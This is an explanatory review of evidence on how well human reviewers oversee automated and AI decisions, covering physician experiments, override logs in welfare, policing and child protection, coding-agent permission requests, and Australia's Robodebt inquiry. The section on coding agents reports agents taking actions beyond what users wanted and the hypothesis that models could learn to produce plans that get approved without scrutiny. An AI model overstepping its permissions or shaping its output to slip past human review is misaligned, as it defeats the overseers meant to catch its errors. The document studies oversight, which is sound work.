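A reviewer might miss individual errors but still notice that a system has become unreliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested this with 48 physicians, who classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

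The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

By Neely's figures, the physicians were right about 81% of the time when the AI was right 90% of the time, and about 58% of the time when it was always wrong. Suppose a system is either working, with 90% accuracy, or always wrong. Review then loses 9 correct answers in every 100 cases while the system works and gains 58 when it is broken, so it improves accuracy overall only if the system is broken for more than about 13% of cases. A hospital would do better to detect the breakdown and switch the system off. Neely reports that the researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

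Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a more direct way to discover that an AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

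The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

Physicians' treatment choices could make the false label look correct. At those rates of treatment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To detect the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only, or treat both groups at the same rate.

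In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians again gave it more often to patients labelled highly sensitive, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for them and 47.2 for the others.

The task was artificial in that the physicians had no medical histories or test results, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues think many probably assumed that it had. They add that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is usually sensible. Even so, the results suggest that a hospital should not count on its doctors to notice a faulty tool from watching their own patients. A statistician with the same records could compare treated patients across the two labels in a few minutes.

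### Forming a judgement first

One cognitive forcing technique is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick, habitual thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early test of cognitive forcing with AI, found that it reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. It helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought, but people tended to like and trust a design less the better they performed with it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much friction can overload people and make their work worse.

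Evidence from medicine is mixed on when clinicians should see an AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming a view. But other research on diagnostic software found that early suggestions made doctors more accurate, while suggestions that came after they had formed a hypothesis hardly helped.

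Both findings make sense if forming a judgement first weakens the AI's influence whether its advice is good or bad. The net effect then depends on how often the AI is wrong. The weaker reviewer from the earlier calculations overrides 30% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If answering first raised those figures to 50% and 8%, she would catch more errors, but with a system that was wrong 10% of the time, the error rate after her review would rise from 11.5% to 12.2%. With a system that was wrong 30% of the time, it would fall from 24.5% to 20.6%.

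The results of the heart-sound study are harder to explain. One group of physicians gave their own view before seeing the AI's, and did no better overall. In the final block, when the AI was always wrong, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. A technique that makes people more independent should have helped most in that block. But the block also paired sounds with mismatched visual cues, so the physicians' first impressions may have been poor, and people tend to stick to a first answer. With only 48 physicians, the difference could also be due to chance. Hospitals still have good reason to test the technique on their own staff before relying on it.

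### Explanations and warning lights

An explanation might help a reviewer find the flaw in a recommendation, or it might make a bad recommendation more convincing. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. But in their 2026 meta-analysis, they found that people improved more with generative AI when it gave explanations. This result is exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

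The form of the explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left in GPT-4's own errors and planted none.

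Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The table shows how often each group rejected GPT-4's diagnosis. The rates are given as ranges because they varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses rejected (catch rate) | Correct diagnoses rejected (false-override rate) |
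|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| List of five | 65% (top of the list) | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 70% | 6–9% |

Radiologists were least likely to catch GPT-4's errors when it gave a list of five possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They credit step-by-step reasoning with helping doctors recognise errors, but it raised the catch rate only compared with the list, not compared with a bare diagnosis. Doctors did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a bare diagnosis because they overrode correct advice less often and because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

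Rejecting a wrong diagnosis was also much easier than replacing it with the right one. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. In 100 cases with step-by-step reasoning, it would get 80 right, and the radiologists would accept about 73 to 75 of those answers. They would reject 14 of its 20 wrong answers, but because they would get fewer than 80 cases right overall, they can have correctly diagnosed no more than about seven of those 20. A catch rate can therefore make review look more useful than it is. But noticing an error may be enough when reviewers can order another scan or ask a colleague.

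A warning about a particular case might work better than an explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial of AI-trained physicians. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and a score and a coloured traffic light for each piece of advice. The score was the average of ratings by three AI models from different families.

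The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the clearest success among the recent trials, and it fits the signal-detection view that reviewers need better information, not just more caution. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear from the trial which of them helped.

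The lights may also work less well in ordinary use. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has written into otherwise good advice, but they may be much worse at spotting ChatGPT's own errors, because models trained on similar material can get the same things wrong. A green light on a wrong diagnosis might then make a doctor less careful than no light would. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's own errors would show how serious the problem is.

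### Training and experience

Drawing on the mammogram study, the EDPS recommends showing radiologists how confident the AI is and training them in its strengths and limits. The traffic-light trial gives some support for showing confidence, but the evidence for training is weaker than it may seem.

The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training that taught them to evaluate AI output critically, but it did not fully protect them from flawed advice. Both groups had the same training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, because all 60 participants were trained. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the physicians and give flawed advice to everyone.

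Professional experience seems to help. The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. It also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check independently. This may be why expertise matters, since a senior radiologist can check a rating by looking at the image.

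Physicians in the drug experiments saw only the labels and the recoveries, so their clinical knowledge was of little use. They made the same mistakes as members of the public had in an earlier version of the task. A hospital that wants good reviewers therefore needs people who know the subject and can see the evidence. If junior doctors do most of the checking because their time is cheaper, the same procedure will be much less effective.

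### Accountability and the employer's interests

None of the recent trials varied whether reviewers had to answer for their decisions, so the main evidence is much older. In an experiment published in 2000 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions.

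What people are accountable for may matter as much as whether they are accountable. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard too, but it counted the cases they had cleared. Students in a simulation also had no reason to protect themselves by agreeing with the system.

An employer's priorities can affect review in other ways. The largest of these experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

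The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to play job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among other facts, and a "fair" model left both out. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either with help from one of the models or without AI. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

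The researchers told participants with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

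Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. They rejected much useful advice, yet the advice they accepted was enough to shift their choices towards the model's preferences. An auditor reading a log of their decisions might have taken the frequent overrides as a sign of independent judgement.

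EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment does not measure how often reviewers catch errors, because discrimination showed up across many choices and no single choice was clearly an error.

The evidence about employers comes from later interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, and people may behave differently from how they describe themselves. The experiment did not test whether an employer's priorities affect reviewers' decisions, because it rewarded everyone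 for picking productive or reliable applicants. Researchers could test this by paying some participants for performance alone and others for performance and equal treatment, then comparing how often each group overrode the biased model.

The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The drug experiments suggest that feedback on individual cases may not be enough, since physicians saw 60 results and drew the wrong conclusion. A summary might work better, because decision-makers would not have to find the pattern themselves. It could tell a recruiter, for example, that she had rejected 70% of the women and 40% of the men whom the fair model recommended.

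### From the laboratory to the workplace

Experimenters usually plant errors far more often than a good system makes them. The AI was wrong in half of the cases in the chatbot trials and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated luggage missed about 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but about 30% when they appeared in only 1%. Reviewers of a system that is wrong once in 100 cases may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than the experiments suggest.

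The sessions were also short. Participants in the chatbot trial worked for at most 75 minutes, and the recruiters and bankers made 12 choices. Nobody had time to become bored, lose skills or fall behind with other work, all of which would probably make review worse. But they also had no time to learn which errors a system tends to make. A radiologist who has used one tool for a year may know that it makes more errors on a certain kind of scan, and check those scans more carefully.

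The AI systems were simulated or are now out of date. The mammogram study used no real AI, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment worked with GPT-4, which got a fifth or more of its diagnoses wrong. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer has to be much more selective about overriding them to improve on their results. Their remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. Results from 2023 or 2025 can show how people respond to wrong advice, but they don't establish the catch rate for a system a hospital buys in 2027.

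Most importantly, participants worked alone. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse may still catch a wrong dose that the doctor misses, and a doctor who is unsure can examine the patient again. Participants had no such help, but they also had no manager pressing them to finish quickly. Reviewers with information the system lacks may do considerably better than these experiments suggest, as child-welfare screeners did when they overrode many of a risk tool's faulty scores.

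## Records of how often officials and users overrule automated decisions

Agencies and companies often log whether staff accepted or changed what their software recommended. These logs cover thousands of real decisions by people who had backlogs and managers. Researchers and journalists mostly use them to calculate the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff changed.

### Two offices that override 2%

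Suppose two benefits offices use the same software. In each office, the software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and staff override 20 of its decisions, or 2%. At the first office, 18 overrides correct mistakes and two reverse correct decisions, which leaves 34 errors. Staff at the second office override decisions roughly at random, so only one override corrects a mistake and 19 reverse correct decisions. This leaves 68 errors, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed the claims.

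An inspector could tell the offices apart by following up the overridden claims, as with the two reviewers compared earlier. She would learn less from the approved claims, because about 3% are wrong at the first office and 5% at the second, and a small sample might look the same at both. She would still have to check some approved claims to learn how many errors the better office misses. Its staff are nearly always right when they override, but they catch only 18 of the 50 errors.

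If someone knows the software's error rate, the override rate also sets an upper limit on the catch rate. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and staff override 2% of its outputs, they can't have caught more than 40% of its errors, even if every override was right.

### Low override rates in Poland, Catalonia and Spain

In 2014, Poland began using an algorithm to sort job seekers into groups. Advisers changed the result in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Besides the workloads and pressure from managers mentioned earlier, Panoptykon cited advisers' belief that the computer was objective as a reason they rarely changed the result.

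If the algorithm put even 5% of job seekers in the wrong group, advisers corrected at most about 12% of its mistakes. But its real error rate is unknown, and it is hard to define a wrong group because a job seeker's later success depended partly on the help that came with the group. Some disagreement may also be missing from the log. An adviser entered the answers to 24 questions during an interview, and the algorithm scored them. An adviser who expected a bad result could record a different answer instead of overriding the result.

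Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, how likely an inmate is to commit another violent crime. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool's rating in 3.2% of cases. No tool predicts crime with 97% accuracy, so staff must have accepted many predictions that turned out to be wrong. But many of those errors may have been impossible to spot at the time. For example, a prisoner who shows every sign of low risk may reoffend after losing a job, which neither the tool nor a psychologist could have foreseen.

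Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. The rating helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers keep the calculated rating about 95% of the time. They are allowed to raise it but not lower it, which makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. Because of this rule, the override rate doesn't include cases where an officer thought the rating was too high.

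The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whose cases were in VioGén. The system had rated 55 of the women at low or negligible risk. An officer who raised those ratings might have saved some of them, but the figure doesn't show how many of the 55 ratings an attentive officer would have questioned. VioGén gives most women one of its two lowest ratings, so some killings would occur in that group even if every rating were as good as the evidence allowed. Someone would have to read the case files to see what the officers knew before judging them.

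### Judges who depart from risk scores

American judges have overruled risk scores much more freely. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gave judges a score to help them sentence people convicted of certain felonies. The scores influenced sentences at first, but judges seemed to use them less over time, and the economists found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who get higher scores because young people are more likely to reoffend.

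Those overrides were mistakes if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. An override can therefore reflect a disagreement about the purpose of a decision, which data on reoffending can't settle.

Alex Albright found a more troubling pattern in Kentucky's bail decisions, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), note that the resulting decisions were more unequal than either the judges' earlier decisions or the algorithm's recommendations. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), attribute the pattern to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more closely, and to judges setting aside low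 and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Both of these papers are mainly about child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where overrides had nearly the opposite effect.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener in Allegheny County recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The original version used county records on the family, such as earlier reports, jail stays and use of public services, to estimate how likely a child was to be reported again or placed in foster care. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, though a supervisor could still overrule it.

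For more than a year, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data about some families. In many cases a database query returned zero instead of the count of past events. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and her co-authors compared the scores that staff saw with the corrected ones, in data covering 11,802 reports. The fault offered a rare chance to see what trained staff do with bad scores, because no ethics board would let researchers plant such errors in real child-protection cases.

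Staff were good at finding danger that the tool had missed. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The displayed score made little difference to how often they investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Later outcomes suggest that these were good decisions. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the investigators who visited the families did not see the score. They were therefore not just repeating the tool's assessment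 or reacting to a visible discrepancy.

The evidence that staff caught false alarms is weaker. They overruled 43% of the mandatory labels that appeared only because of the fault, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. They were somewhat more likely to reject a faulty label than a correct one, but they let most of the faulty ones stand. For scores below the top group, they hardly distinguished overstated scores from accurate ones.

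These figures only approximate catch rates and false-override rates, because a corrected score is still a prediction and a supervisor may have good reason to close a case that really does score 18. The override rate also depends on the counting method. Cheng and colleagues put it at 21% for mandatory labels, but they counted children instead of reports and used the corrected scores.

Alternatively, staff may never have noticed anything wrong with the scores. A screener who relied mainly on her own reading of a file would agree more with the corrected score than with the faulty one, because she and the tool were using the same county records. Even so, staff seem to have given the score some weight without letting it replace their own judgement. After the agency adopted the tool, it still investigated about 45% of reports, but the share of the riskiest reports it investigated rose from 58%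 to 71%.

That protected many families from the fault, but faulty scores continued to appear until December 2017. Someone had to compare the tool's inputs with the underlying records to find the cause, which is a job for organisational oversight.

### What the screeners had to work with

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 of the staff in 2021. Screeners complained that the tool did not take account of the current allegation, which they had just heard on the phone. They could also open the county's data system, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had misread it. In one case the researchers watched, a family with a long record of contact with public services scored 20, the maximum. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. In another, the tool recommended closing a report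 that a mother was withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The screener wanted to investigate because there had been a similar report before.

The procedure helped too. Screeners assessed the family and wrote down a recommendation before they ran the tool, much like the reviewers in experiments on cognitive forcing. Supervisors then read the report and could send it back with questions. Everyone worked in one room, so screeners could ask whoever had taken the last call about the same family. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label but were otherwise free to disagree with the tool.

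De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the screeners in their data had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of operators. It is more pressing here because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, screeners did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendations, so new staff could not easily find out when they had been wrong.

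By contrast, Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the patient's file, and Polish advisers had little time or encouragement to disagree. But information and freedom can't be the whole explanation, because Kentucky's judges had a great deal of discretion and made bail more unequal. In Allegheny, the second reader or the screeners' habit of questioning how the data came about may have made a difference. None of these studies varied one feature at a time, so we can't tell from them which features mattered.

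### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues also compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone, assuming that a score of 15 or more would always lead to an investigation. Around the time of publication the county sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected results.

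| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Following the tool alone would have meant investigating more children of both races, which might exaggerate the racial gap. But investigating only the children with a mandatory label would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points. Staff narrowed the gap mostly unintentionally, by discounting long records of welfare, public health care or past reports, which they thought raised poor families' scores. Black families were more likely to have such records.

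The correction also changed the measured accuracy of the tool alone from 4.5 points above the staff's to 2 points below it. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. Accuracy is also hard to define here because an investigation changes what happens to the child. If a visit leads a family to get help, there may be no further reports about the child, and the decision to investigate will then look like an error.

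Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", since the county never intended to let the tool decide by itself. They compare staff decisions before and after the tool arrived, using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among reports with the highest scores, where investigation became the default. With the tool, staff also missed fewer children who later entered foster care. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, but their method is standard, and they checked that the gap had not already been closing.

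Their criticism is fair if the question is whether the county should have bought the tool, but the software alone is the right baseline for measuring what human review adds. The two results are also compatible. Staff made up for the tool's tendency to give Black families high scores, and the tool's default limited how differently staff could treat families with the same score, so a county that removed either one might do worse.

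Grimon and Mills ran a field experiment with a similar tool, reported in *Better Together?* (2025). They gave child-protection workers access to the score at random, which rules out most other explanations for a change. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it also reduced hospital stays for injuries. Only about 4% of the children involved were Black, so the result on race may not carry over to a county like Allegheny.

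### Seconds per decision

Review times can sometimes show whether people properly reviewed automated decisions when override rates cannot. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 denials, or about 100 hours in total. If a proper review takes five minutes, they could have properly reviewed at most 1,200 cases in that time, or 0.4% of them.

Long review times prove much less, because a file can stay open while the reviewer answers email. An average can also hide a mix of careful and careless reviews, so an investigator should ask for the time spent on each case as well as the average.

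Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking how review times change. Reviewers may have stopped paying attention if they take less and less time but approve just as much, or if they take no longer when the work gets more complicated. They may also have become faster at a familiar task. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which the paper also recommends, can distinguish the two. The paper warns that managers could use such monitoring to judge employees, who would then have a reason to game it.

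### AI agents that ask for permission

Mitchell and her co-authors focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. A coding agent, for instance, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and often stops to ask for permission. The programmer is then both a user who wants the job finished and an overseer who is supposed to prevent damage.

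Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Those rates could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, and noticing that takes less expertise than noticing that a command is dangerous.

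To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

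The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A programmer protecting her company's database would probably be more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, but the classifier does worse on less obvious cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

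### Approval fatigue

The study offers some support for the central argument of Mitchell and colleagues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who must approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who leave their work to an agent. They further warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train new models, a tired user's careless approval will count as a success, and models may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. This last step is a hypothesis, and most of their evidence on fading skills comes from other kinds of automation.

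Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, and more breaks or shorter sessions could at best restore that rate.

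Part of the problem is that requests often don't tell users what they are agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the request was uninformative; for example, a user might see a short command that runs a setup script and have no way of knowing what it contains. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

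By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. Experience seems to make this more common. Another Anthropic study, reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, found that people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic reads this as growing trust. However, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

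An experiment with 113 people suggests that asking users to set rules in advance does not solve this. Participants who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than those who approved each action or left the job to an automated reviewer, according to Salerno and colleagues' summary of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). A person had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that got through.

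Another option is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little harm, and have it request permission only to act outside the sandbox. Anthropic found that this reduced permission requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making the classifier the default. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users often chose between the two, so the groups may have been doing different work. With the classifier on, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.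 Those requests are more likely to matter than routine ones, and a user who sees few of them should be less tired. But she may have been doing something else for an hour, and will have to work out what the agent has done before she can answer sensibly.

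## Inquiries and outside reviews of single organisations

A log can show that an official approved a decision, but it rarely shows who had doubts, whom they told and why nobody acted. To find that out, outsiders need to read the organisation's emails and the legal advice it received, and to question people who are willing or compelled to answer, but few get this much access.

### How Robodebt removed the manual check

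From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, later investigated it. Royal commissions can compel evidence, and this one heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview, which begins with the process the scheme replaced. The Department of Human Services (DHS) had for years compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details of the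 payments. The department claimed a debt only after these checks.

Robodebt took the officers out of most cases. DHS sent the person a letter telling her to go online and explain the discrepancy. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain it, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result. It did the same if she confirmed the figure, which many people did because it was correct. DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week.

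Averaging could produce a debt that a person did not owe, because the law based benefits on income in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then bills her for benefits she was entitled to.

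The department had reason to expect this on a large scale, because only about 40% of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The inquiry established that the government had no lawful basis for claiming a debt from averaged income alone, and that lawyers had warned of this before the scheme began. Some people did owe money, but the inquiry could not determine how much, and nobody knows how many of the debts were false.

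### What happened to the legal advice

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. Ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

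Eleven days later, officials had drafted a proposal for cabinet that said no legislation was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely said that the department would assess income the same way as before. Cabinet had the power to stop the scheme, but the paper it received left out the main reason to do so.

Some officials had objected. Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, was concerned that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A colleague shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them. Other staff told the commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

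The promised savings made it hard to restore the manual check. The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, most of it from Robodebt. The first stage alone covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review at the old rate of 20,000 files a year.

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. DSS then obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought the government could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case in support. For the next two years the department held both this favourable opinion and the earlier unfavourable one.

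### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, was examining the scheme at the time. DSS gave his office the 2017 opinion and withheld the one from 2014. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said that DHS had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax data. Holmes found this untrue, because the original plan had also let people do that. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) later concluded that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to.

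A draft of the Ombudsman's report raised questions about the scheme's legality, but the final version did not. The deception doesn't fully explain this, since the Ombudsman's office had both opinions before it published and could see that they conflicted. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, told the royal commission he had still doubted the department's advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

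DHS officials had commented on the Ombudsman's draft report and contributed to its recommendations. InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022) describes how one of them later boasted in a job application that he had "shaped" the report. He told the commission that this was normal practice and that the Ombudsman could have rejected the suggestions. He had a point, because an agency that sees a draft can correct real mistakes, but the final report left out the most important question.

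The published report found many technical problems but accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had. Ministers then used the report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Canberra Times quoted the commission as saying that the report gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy". Without the investigation, critics would at least not have had to argue against its findings.

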